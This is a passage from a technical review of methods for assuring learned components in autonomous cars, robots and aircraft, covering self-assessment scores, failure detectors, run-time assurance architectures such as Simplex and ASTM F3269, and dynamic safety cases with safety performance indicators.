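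Israelsen and colleagues tested the score with planners that looked different numbers of steps ahead. On a network of 13 junctions, planners looking 6 to 10 steps ahead matched a trusted planner that looked 9 ahead. On a network of 45 junctions, where the trusted planner looked 25 ahead, only those looking 22 and 28 steps ahead came close. The score therefore showed that a planner adequate for the small network was inadequate for the large one. Oddly, a planner looking one step ahead scored 0.83 on the large network. The suggested explanation is that planners looking 4 to 19 steps ahead could foresee enough danger to wait, and lost points by doing so.

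### The missing factors

Both of these scores depend on the MDP being accurate. If the model leaves out potholes, the simulated runs will too, and the truck will get a high score for a road that breaks its axle. The remaining three factors are meant to address this problem, but none of them has been fully implemented.

Alignment with user intent covers whether the rewards reflect what the user prefers and whether the states and actions include everything that matters for the task. Engineers could check the first by adapting existing methods that infer preferences from behaviour, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can measure the second. Past experience, also still a proposal, would let the truck use what other trucks have learned, for example that the gang now saves fuel by waiting in ambush at awkward junctions.

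These gaps matter a lot because the factors engineers can calculate assume the model is right. Israelsen and colleagues compare the danger to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. They propose checking the scores against results on real tasks, using measures such as the Brier score.

### Before, during and after a task

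Before a task, the confidence value helps somebody decide whether to assign the task. Afterwards, engineers can compare the prediction with the result and decide whether the software needs work. During the task, the value goes out of date whenever conditions change, but continually repeating the simulations to update it takes a lot of computation.

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) repeat the simulations only when something unexpected happens. They measure how unexpected an observation is with the surprise index, the total probability of all less likely observations, so a lower index means a bigger surprise. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 10 m along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 m, but it is only 8 m along. The chance of being at least 2 m off in either direction is about 5%, so the surprise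 index is about 0.05. If the index falls below a threshold, the robot runs new simulations from its current position and sends the operator a new confidence value. The table of factors lists this as the partial method for model quality.

In simulation, the index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a patch of rough ground, 0.16 when the model omitted the patch, and 0.08 when a wall missing from the model blocked the path. Each figure comes from 20 runs. In another test with both obstacles, the robot's confidence of finishing within 60 seconds of driving dropped at the rough ground and fell almost to zero at the wall. The printed formula can't give a value below 0.5, so the software presumably used a different version. Higher thresholds made the confidence values more accurate but required more computation.

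Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds. Each new set of simulations took 46 seconds, which the researchers left out of the driving time. A car at 100 km/h covers nearly 1.3 km in that time. Each set had only ten simulated runs, and even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The surprise index also covers only the quantities that engineers choose to monitor, which in these tests were the robot's coordinates. Coordinates can show that a robot is stuck, but a car that fails to detect the cones and drives smoothly into a closed lane will be where its model predicted, so the index will show no surprise until the car hits something.

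### Robots that ask for help

Many newer robots plan with a language model, which has no MDP to simulate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, Princeton University and Google DeepMind, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should stop and ask for help.

In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question, and the software reads the probability that the model gives each answer. The software then uses conformal prediction to choose which answers to keep. If only one answer remains, the robot goes ahead. If answers for both bowls remain, it asks the person which one to use.

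If each step is right 90% of the time, five independent steps will all be right only 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences of steps instead of on single steps, so the guarantee applies to the complete plan. The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks and that the person answers correctly. It also covers only the choice of steps, so a robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it.

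### Predicting failure in vision-language-action robots

Task failures, such as dropped bowls, are a bigger problem for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and directly output the robot's movements. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for these models, reports that they succeed on 80–90% of the kinds of tasks they were trained on but only 30–60% of new ones.

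The detector is a small neural network that computes a failure score at each moment from the values in the last layer of the VLA model. It learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts at several tasks. The method depends on failures in different tasks producing similar values in the model. In one recording, the values moved into a region typical of failures when the robot dropped a pot. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold, which varies during the task.

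The tests used three VLA models in simulation, with some tasks left out of the detector's training. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen failed attempt higher than a randomly chosen successful one (50% for guessing).

| Method | Tasks in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own output probabilities (best of four versions) | 55.8% | 61.6% |
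| Distance from earlier successes and failures (best version) | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| SAFE, version that scores each moment separately | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, version with a memory of earlier moments | 82.3% | 77.0% |

A VLA model's output probabilities (first row) are the easiest confidence values to obtain, but they were not much better than guessing. Comparing several sampled movements worked better, but producing ten samples instead of one slowed two of the models by factors of 1.5 and 2.2, while *SAFE* adds less than a millisecond.

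An area of 78% is still modest. If the scores of successes and failures follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that stops 10% of successful attempts would catch only about 42% of failures. A robot that fails half of its new tasks would then fail without warning in about 29 of every 100 attempts. The conformal threshold limits false alarms on successful attempts but does not limit missed failures. It is also calibrated on familiar tasks, so even the false-alarm limit may not hold on new ones.

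The detector was also the most accurate method on a real robot arm, in tests with 13 tasks and 60 recorded attempts at each. In the failed attempts that the paper illustrates, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. An alarm at that point can call a person over to help, but it can't prevent a spill if the object is a pan of hot oil. The tests covered only robots that handle objects, and it is unclear whether a detector trained on one type of robot would work on another.

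Researchers are trying other signals. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses perturbations to estimate uncertainty. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) aims to predict failures and identify their type.

### What people do with the reports

A confidence value for a task helps only if the person who receives it makes better decisions. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises the largest FaMSeC experiment, which tested this with the doughnut truck and 255 paid online participants. Each participant received the outcome score, the solver-quality score, both or neither, and decided whether to dispatch the truck for each of 40 deliveries. They lost many points if the gang caught a truck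 they had dispatched, and a few if they cancelled. People who received the scores earned clearly more points, trusted the truck slightly more, and took about as long to decide.

This is good evidence that the scores contain usable information. But as in ReSonAte's test, the predictions and the results came from the same simulation, an advantage that a dispatcher of real trucks wouldn't have.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed asked 155 online participants to get a simulated robot across a grid with craters that ended the task and debris that threw the robot off course. Participants could steer the robot themselves, let it drive, or abort. Some worked with a robot that drove well and others with one that often moved at random. Participants saw no confidence report for some tasks. For the others, one group saw a confidence label based on 100 simulations and another saw a label the software had picked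 at random. No participant knew which group they were in.

Participants failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with no report, but they aborted more often, so part of the improvement may have come from giving up on hard tasks. Aborting lost them 3 points, compared with 5 for failing. The effect was also fairly small. Conlon and colleagues give its size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but calculating it from their test figures gives about 0.15. The quality of the robot's driving affected failures much more, with an effect size of 0.35. Trust rose slightly with genuine reports, but the increase was not statistically significant.

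Participants let the robot drive more when the label was good and steered more when it was bad, and they tended to do this whether or not the label was accurate. This is the most worrying result for anyone planning to install such a display, because people would give an overconfident robot more freedom when it needs supervision. Most participants apparently couldn't tell a genuine label from a random one, even though they could watch the robot drive.

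In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) put 59 people in a simulator with an automated car and showed some of them how uncertain the car was about its ability to keep driving. Those who saw this display took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road.

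Helldin and colleagues see this as a benefit, because drivers could do other things without giving up safety. That is fair as long as the display warns drivers whenever they are needed. If the car shows high confidence but is wrong about a closed lane, a driver who has learned to rely on the display is worse off than one who was nervously watching the road.

The display itself can also be a burden. In another simulator study, *Automation transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues showed drivers the car's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number. They took over from the car more safely, but their workload went up and they did worse at the other task they had been given.

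A company is unlikely to make up for badly calibrated confidence values by warning users about them. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied people who made decisions using an AI's advice. Badly calibrated confidence values led to worse decisions, and participants found it hard to notice the poor calibration. When they were told about it, they did notice, but then they ignored too much good advice and their decisions were no better.

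## Limiting what the learned component can do

A company that can't trust a learned component's estimate of its own reliability can design the rest of the machine so that safety doesn't depend on that estimate. The car should then stop in time even if the cone detector wrongly reports an empty lane with a confidence of 0.99, because a simpler part that engineers have verified takes over.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues for this approach, starting from the limits of testing. In airliners, catastrophic failures must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. Supporting that rate by testing alone would therefore take about 115,000 years, or more than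 a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Aircraft makers can justify claiming such rates because they understand their designs. If analysis makes engineers 95% confident that a design has no faults, then after n hours without a failure they can expect about 10n more. A small fleet that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year therefore needs only 10,000 hours of testing, and its record in service helps to justify a larger fleet the next year. Nobody can analyse a large neural network well enough to get that initial confidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby want the safety argument to rest on other parts of the system.

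### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby take what they call the dependability perspective, in which engineers trust learned components as little as possible and guard them with simpler ones. In the pure form of this view, the safety case does not rely on a learned component behaving well, however well it did in tests.

The trustworthiness perspective tries to justify trust in the learned components themselves, through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Training a detector scenario by scenario and using uncertainty wrappers both mostly follow this perspective. Its appeal is that a learned component is often the only part that can recognise a cone 100 m away. Bloomfield and Rushby object that people who take this view often fail to assess realistically how much harm a failure could do and how much confidence is therefore needed. They accept that both perspectives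 have merit and that real systems will usually combine them.

Engineers can similarly divide risk controls into intrinsic ones, which are part of the learned component, and extrinsic ones, which act on it from outside. Retraining the cone detector on night-time closures is an intrinsic control, while a speed limit enforced by separate software is extrinsic. The next retraining could undo the improvement at night, but it can't change the speed limit.

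### Simplex and ASTM F3269

Most designs of this kind descend from the Simplex architecture, a name that Seto and co-authors proposed in 1998. Lui Sha described its purpose in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". It has four parts:

- The learned controller normally runs the machine. It performs best, but nobody has verified it.
- The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have verified. It may do much less, such as braking in a straight line.
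- The monitor checks whether the machine is getting close to a limit.
- The switch connects either the learned controller or the fallback to the brakes and steering.

ASTM International, a standards body, adapted this design for unmanned aircraft in its 2017 standard F3269. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the approach run-time assurance and the unverified part a "complex function". Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) puts a learned component in that role. The component may still behave unexpectedly, but the parts around it should keep that behavior from affecting safety.

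The complex function can even be a person. One of the standard's examples is the ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which lets the pilot fly until a crash is imminent. It then takes control, performs a recovery manoeuvre and hands the aircraft back.

F3269 uses two limits to decide when to switch. The machine must never cross the outer limit, and if it does, the whole arrangement has failed. The trigger threshold lies inside the outer limit, and when the machine crosses it, the monitor hands control to the fallback. If the fallback brings the machine back inside the threshold, the learned controller can resume. Otherwise, the fallback may have to stay in control and hold the machine between the two limits.

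Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues helped write the revised standard and explain the thinking behind it in *ASTM F3269* (2021). The monitor, switch and fallback have to meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. That is a lot of work, but engineers can verify a braking rule, which they can't do for a large neural network. The revision also lets makers upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This is a considerable advantage for learned components, which otherwise have to repeat all their testing after retraining.

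ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a good complex function. For example, a car with a poor cone detector would keep making emergency stops, even if its emergency brake worked well.

### How early to switch

The car needs 64 m to stop from 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) at 6 m/s², but the monitor can't wait until the first cone is 64 m away. It has to detect the problem, the switch has to operate and the brakes have to build up pressure. If all this takes half a second, the car covers another 14 m. For speed v, delay t and braking rate b, the switch must happen at a distance of at least:

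d = vt + v²/2b = 14 + 64 = 78 m

If the monitor switches at 64 m instead, the car reaches the first cone at 46 km/h. F3269 therefore requires designers to work out every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, and recommends adding a safety margin.

The threshold is right only for the braking rate the engineers assumed. On a wet road where the car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 110 m to stop. If the monitor still switches at 78 m, the fallback works as designed, but the car hits the cones at 58 km/h. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) deals with a similar problem, in which a physical failure changes how the machine responds and the original Simplex design no longer works.

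Switching at 110 m in all weathers would solve this, but the monitor would then often interrupt a learned controller that was about to change lanes safely. F3269 calls for designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms. They should also prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth.

Engineers also have to establish the conditions in which the guard works. F3269 defines coverage as the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the danger and at least one fallback can deal with it. Suppose the guard's radar reliably detects an obstacle from 60 m. With the same half-second delay, the car can stop within that distance from speeds up to 86 km/h on a dry road and 72 km/h on a wet one. If the radar is unreliable in heavy rain, the guard has no coverage then at any speed.

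At 100 km/h, this car is outside its coverage even on a dry road, however good its learned detector is. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can respond to such a gap either by developing a better monitor or fallback or by forbidding operation in those conditions.

### NASA's runway centreline tracking

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, NASA Ames Research Center, 2024) applies run-time assurance to an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along the middle of a runway. A camera on the right wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple conventional controller uses these estimates to steer while the aircraft rolls at a constant low speed. The tests took place in X-Plane, a flight simulator.

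Each simulated run took about three minutes, so the researchers couldn't try every combination of conditions. Their tool, SYSAI, fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next run to most improve the model, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. For example, they mapped which starting positions and headings kept the aircraft within 40 ft (12 m) of the centreline.

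The network had trained only on images from 9 a.m. It did well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft was casting a shadow on the runway and the system effectively stopped working.

The researchers also compared two networks. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors when it was far out on the opposite side. Both were good enough on a clean runway image because the conventional controller tolerated their errors. When the researchers simulated a speck of dirt on the lens, the network that did better overall failed for some positions of the speck, while the weaker network was less sensitive to dirt.

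He and Schumann turned these findings into rules for a runtime monitor, which reads its inputs once a second. These are some of them:

| Danger | Rule | Where the monitor gets its information |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon shadow | Operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. | Clock |
| Dirt in a critical part of the image | Change to the network that tolerates dirt | Checks on the camera image |
| Drifting off the right-hand side | Don't stay far to the right and pointing right for more than 10 seconds | The network's estimates of position and heading |
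| Repeated switching | Don't switch back and forth too often | Record of earlier switches |

The clock rule is the most convincing, because a clock works equally well in shadow. It could be stricter, since it allows half an hour of operation after performance starts to drop. The drift rule is much weaker. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the monitor has the same wrong position and the rule doesn't trigger. He and Schumann add a navigation system such as GPS as another input, but they don't treat its measurements as verified.

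Their design also differs from F3269 in what happens when the active network breaks a rule. The monitor first looks for another network that should do well in the current conditions, and it uses the verified fallback only if there isn't one. This keeps the aircraft moving more of the time, but safety then depends on whether the statistical analysis picked the right network. The paper reports no trial of the complete monitor, so it is unknown how many runway departures the rules would prevent or how many false alarms they would cause.

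### A high score is not permission

A monitor has to combine its checks. Zabolotnii (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Score* that no single trust score, such as the sum of those checks, should give a machine the authority to act. The paper is about software agents, but the argument applies equally to the car.

Suppose the car adds 0.4 to a risk score if the detector's confidence is low, 0.3 if the feed of planned closures is out of date, and 0.3 if the emergency brake's radar has failed. It keeps driving as long as the total is below 0.5. If only the radar has failed, the score is 0.3, so the car continues at full speed without a working emergency brake. That failure alone should have stopped the car, but the good results on the other two checks offset it.

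Zabolotnii proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a written policy that lists mandatory conditions for each action. If any condition fails or its status is unknown, the machine may not act, whatever the other results are. It must instead try again, use another component, ask a person or stop. A learned component can never authorise a consequential action or change the limits on its own authority. Low confidence may reduce what the machine is allowed to do, but an independent check is required however high the confidence is.

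The evidence for the contract comes from artificial cases in which a software agent proposes to change a file. With the example weights and threshold, a score let through 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked. When tuned with hindsight, the score matched the contract's decision in every case. That happens when the threshold is so low that any single warning reaches it, which makes the score equivalent to a list of mandatory conditions.

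A different company's language model wrote further cases without seeing the rules. On these, the contract and the tuned score each let through 35 of 79 faulty actions. Neither rule can respond to a problem that no check detects. In the car example, the contract would prevent driving with a failed radar but wouldn't help with a closed lane that no sensor recognises.

### When the guard has to see

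The main difficulty for this approach is that some guards depend on learned perception themselves. Others don't. A conventional navigation system can detect whether a drone is inside its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back if it isn't. Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems "assuredly guarded". A guard for a car needs data on where other road users are and which lanes are open, and engineers usually need learned components to get it. If the guard and the learned controller use the same data, and it omits the cones that close a lane, the guard will approve a path into that lane.

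Explicit rules don't remove the risk from perception errors. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want learned models to produce a structured description of the world that conventional software can check. They acknowledge that perception errors carry over into that description, and want components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. But nothing triggers that report when a detector is wrong with high confidence.

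In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with her bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs a little over three seconds to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, and it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used these classifications would have had no better information.

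Engineers can avoid learned perception by giving the guard a much simpler task, such as braking for any solid object ahead. That helps with some collisions, but forward collisions are only part of a 37-category US accident classification cited by Bloomfield and Rushby. They also cite tests in which current emergency brakes did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. And if the first 300 m of the closed lane are empty, the guard has nothing to brake for, so the car is travelling at speed where a road worker could step out.

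### Different sensors and restricted conditions

One option is to give the guard its own way of perceiving the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex design to perception, recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, because copies of a learned component tend to fail together. The nuclear industry uses different designs for the same reason, according to *GURU* (2026).

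Using two different detectors helps, but nobody can establish by how much. If a camera detector and a laser-scanner detector each miss one closure in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss one in a million. But if one closure in 10,000 is so unusual that neither can recognise it, perhaps because a lorry has flattened the cones, both miss at least one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Proving that the failures are independent would take about as much testing as proving the combined rate directly. The detectors may also fail together because they share parts. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors and timing among the things a safety case has to check for such sharing.

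Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different sensors can't provide strong assurance, but would still use them in a middle layer of protection like the one in nuclear plants. One system controls the plant's normal operation, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third, highly assured system shuts it down if the second fails. In a car, a second learned system with its own perception could prevent most dangerous situations, so the crude emergency brake would rarely have to act.

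Suppose the main system causes a dangerous situation once every 100 hours and the middle layer deals with 99 in 100 of them. The brake then has to act once every 10,000 hours. If it fails once in 10,000 attempts, there is one accident every 100 million hours. If the middle layer deals with only 90 in 100, there is one every 10 million hours. So a company that needs the lower accident rate still has to produce good evidence that the middle layer deals with 99 in 100.

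Restricting the ODD can make the guard's task easier. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track needs hardly any perception. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing an ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple guard. Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while on an open motorway the guard could use a camera to see further ahead and reduce speed. As with any ODD, the system has to detect which micro-ODD the car is in, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be simple enough to do without AI. That is plausible for telling a traffic jam from an open road, but much less so for detecting roadworks that began an hour ago.

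### When there is no safe fallback

Even with a perfect monitor, a system needs a safe fallback. For a car, this is usually a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, normally a standstill, that the car enters when it can't continue. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent state, so its fallback must be able to fly and land the aircraft.

The car's fallback also depends on where the car is. It can stop on a hard shoulder, but in a tunnel or beside a line of cones it might have to stop in a live lane, where a lorry could hit it from behind. Some designs therefore check that a fallback will still be possible before they allow a manoeuvre, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes. With such a check, a car could slow down before a stretch with no hard shoulder. The check needs accurate information about the road ahead, so it can fail for the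 same reasons as the detector.

Stopping can also harm people outside the car. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. In 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her several yards as it pulled over. Pulling over was its fallback, but it was the wrong action with a person under the car. Engineers have to analyse the fallback for hazards as carefully as the driving.

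## Tracking the safety case with indicators

An emergency brake makes the car safer only if, for example, the radar detects obstacles from 60 m, and a feed of planned closures does so only if it includes four closures in five. Engineers can collect evidence for such claims before release, but each is also a prediction about roads the cars haven't driven yet. Supporters of the sixth approach want the company to write these predictions down in a safety case, attach a measurement to as many as it can, and keep checking them while the cars are in use. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli named the result a "dynamic safety case" in 2015.

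### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system, arguments for why they are true, and evidence such as test results. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) gives the example of a claim that a car avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the car detects them and manoeuvres around them. Detection and manoeuvring then each become a smaller claim with its own evidence, and a third claim covers stopping when the car cannot get around them.

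The top claim for the cones is that cars collide in closed lanes no more than once in 200 million km. The sub-claims behind that figure are that the feed includes four closures in five, the detector misses no more than one closure in 1,000, and no more than one miss in 20 ends in a collision.

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) explains its terms. A claim is a "goal", a piece of evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. An "assumption" is a condition that the argument takes as true. For example, "no more than one closure in ten is at night" would be an assumption attached to the detector's goal, because the miss rate depends on the share of closures at night.

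Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. For the detector, one defeater would be that nearly all the test closures had a lorry with a flashing arrow. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for each defeater, especially when the engineers dismiss it, so that others can check their reasoning.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires makers to monitor their safety cases with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the maker has to correct the argument, the product or both.

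*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed that an SPI must have a threshold and a claim, because people were applying the term to any useful number. How smoothly a car corners matters to passengers, but it may have nothing to do with crashes, so it is only a key performance indicator (KPI). "Camera 1 misses 1% of cones" isn't an SPI on its own either, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives.

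An SPI also differs from a runtime monitor, which makes a single car slow down or stop. Many SPI violations show up only in the records of a whole fleet, perhaps months later. Suppose the company's fleet covers 100 million km a year. At the claimed rate, it would have a collision in a closed lane every two years on average, and a 39% chance of at least one in any year. One collision therefore doesn't refute the claim, but three in a year would be unlikely if the claim were true.

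Lagging indicators measure harm that has happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure conditions that precede harm. Koopman's examples include how often cars enter the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often several sensors fail together, and how many defects inspectors find in maintenance work. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) says that UL 4600 does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone.

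The company might start with these five:

| Claim or assumption | What the company measures | Violation | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one collision in a closed lane per 200 million km | Such collisions | 3 or more in a year | Lagging |
| At most one entry into a closed lane at speed per 10 million km | Such entries, with or without harm | 4 or more in a month | Leading |
| The detector misses at most one closure in 1,000 | Closures in the feed that cars pass without detecting | 9 or more in a month | Leading |
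| The feed includes at least four closures in five | Share of closures met that were in the feed | Below 78% in a month | Leading |
| At most one closure in ten is at night | Share of closures met at night | Above 13% in a week | Leading |

The thresholds are looser than the claims, to allow for chance variation. A fleet that exactly matched every claim would cross any given threshold in less than 2% of periods.

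If the share of closures at night rose to four in ten, as in the earlier example, the fleet would have about 1.9 collisions a year, and the lagging SPI would have only a 28% chance of showing a violation in any one year. The detector SPI would probably show a violation in the first month. The share of closures at night would cross its threshold in the first week, and it is the cheapest of the three to measure because the company needs little more than a clock. The company would get this early warning because someone wrote down the assumption about night work.

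### Denney and Pai: revising the risk assessment

A violated SPI shows that part of the argument is wrong, but the company also needs to know how much more dangerous its system has become. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) calculate this by feeding the measurements back into the risk assessment behind the safety case.

Denney and Pai are mainly worried about practical drift. An operator relaxes a safeguard slightly to improve the service and nothing bad happens, so it relaxes another. The safety margins shrink until the system runs at a higher risk than anyone approved. They compare this to motorway traffic in which everyone drives faster than the speed limit.

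The example is an aircraft that taxis itself along a wet runway at dusk, at 25 knots. As in the NASA tests described earlier, a neural network estimates its position from camera images. The accident to prevent is running off the side of the runway. The safety case's bow-tie diagram has four prevention barriers, followed by emergency braking as the recovery barrier. One prevention barrier, called perception failover, disengages the network when obscured runway markings lead the aircraft off the centreline.

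This barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests before release, so its estimated success rate is 0.75. Denney and Pai represent the estimate as a beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates whose shape depends on the numbers of successes and failures. For the barrier's SPI, they allow at most two failures in ten taxi operations.

In service, the operator lets the aircraft drift further before disengaging the network, because this gets aircraft off the runway sooner. The barrier then fails four times in ten operations. The safety performance indicator (SPI) counts failures against the original requirement, even though the operator has relaxed it. If the SPI used the relaxed requirement, the same drift might not count as a failure.

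Updating the estimate only requires adding the new counts to the old ones. With 30 successes and 12 failures, the barrier's success rate falls to 30/42, or 0.714. The same records raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. Putting both figures into the bow-tie diagram raises the estimated probability of running off the runway from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000 operations. The risk ratio, the new probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49.

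This hazard stays in the same risk-matrix cell, 4D, although the risk has risen by half. Someone who checked only the matrix might conclude that the change was harmless. Next, the operator allows even larger deviations and applies the emergency brake later, which reduces the brake's estimated success rate to 0.96. The probability of running off the runway is now 2.4 in 10,000, which is 15 times the approved figure and above the target. The operator would still have a 79% chance of completing the next 1,000 operations without an accident, and could easily take such a run as proof that the changes were safe.

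Denney and Pai made up these figures to illustrate the method, and the four failures in their example are weak evidence of drift. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time, as in the tests, would exceed the limit of two failures in 47% of ten-operation periods and would fail four or more times in 22% of them.

The example also counts the other six operations in two incompatible ways. It adds them to the barrier's successes, as if the barrier had disengaged the network six times, but it also treats them as operations in which the markings were visible and the barrier was not needed. If the markings were visible, the barrier failed in all four of the operations that needed it, and its success rate should fall to 24/36, or 0.67.

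The method is still sound despite both problems. It estimates how much risk a violation adds, which helps a company decide what to fix first. A trend in the risk ratio over many months would be more convincing than one batch of ten. Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may doubt such tiny probabilities, and they see relative measures like the ratio as a step towards addressing that doubt. So far, their software carries only the averages through the diagram, without the uncertainty around them.

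ReSonAte also recalculates a bow-tie diagram, but while the machine is moving, whereas Denney and Pai revise theirs between missions, over months or years. They warn that trading safety against performance in each situation, as dynamic risk management does, may create the conditions for practical drift.

### Subjective Logic: revising confidence in a claim

The measurements can also be used to update confidence in a claim directly. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) does this for a learned cone detector.

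Subjective Logic is a method of calculating with uncertain opinions. An opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 into belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is the part the evidence hasn't settled. Given r observations for the claim and s against it:

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

The prior weight W, usually 2, controls how quickly evidence reduces the uncertainty. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With W = 2, the denominator is 2,442, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. A detector that had found 22 cones and missed one would have a similar success rate, but because there is less evidence, its belief would be 0.88 and its uncertainty 0.08.

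Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty by hand, because the engineers may not know how good the test data are. In operation, the SPI monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Four violations in ten frames result in a belief of 6/12, a disbelief of 4/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12 for the SPI.

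The update first uses cumulative fusion to add the new evidence to the old, which reduces the uncertainty. It then applies a "refuting challenger", an operator that Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) developed to represent defeaters. This operator moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Confidence rises slowly if the window has no violations, but any violation lowers it at once.

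A standard Bayesian update would only add the counts. If it started from the test results without the extra uncertainty, six good frames and four bad ones would lower belief from 0.956 to 0.954, too little to notice. Herd and Heinemann use the violations twice, once as ordinary evidence and once as a penalty, because they want a prompt response more than an exact probability. This is reasonable for an alarm, but the result no longer estimates how often the detector finds cones and should not be used as that estimate in a risk calculation.

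In tests in the CARLA driving simulator, belief in the claim dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, and then slowly recovered. Belief rose on a stretch without violations, and some uncertainty remained after a short night-time stretch. The method behaved as intended, but the tests didn't examine whether accidents were more likely when confidence was lower.

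The details of the monitor matter more than the logic. A detector that missed four cones in ten in every frame would never cause a violation, so belief would keep rising even though the detector was far worse than in testing. The monitor also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in the cone detector. Engineers could easily fix both problems by lowering the threshold and skipping empty frames. The method assumes the windows are independent, but neighbouring groups of ten frames usually show nearly the same scene.

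Engineers still have to work out how their confidence in one claim affects their confidence in the claims above it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) require them to state how strongly each claim depends on its support. For example, using ordinary probabilities, suppose engineers are 95% sure that the test closures resemble real ones. They are 98% sure of the detector's miss rate if the closures are realistic, but only 40% sure if they aren't. Their overall confidence in the miss rate is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951. If the top claim depends on four independent claims, each held with that confidence, their confidence in the top claim is only 0.82.

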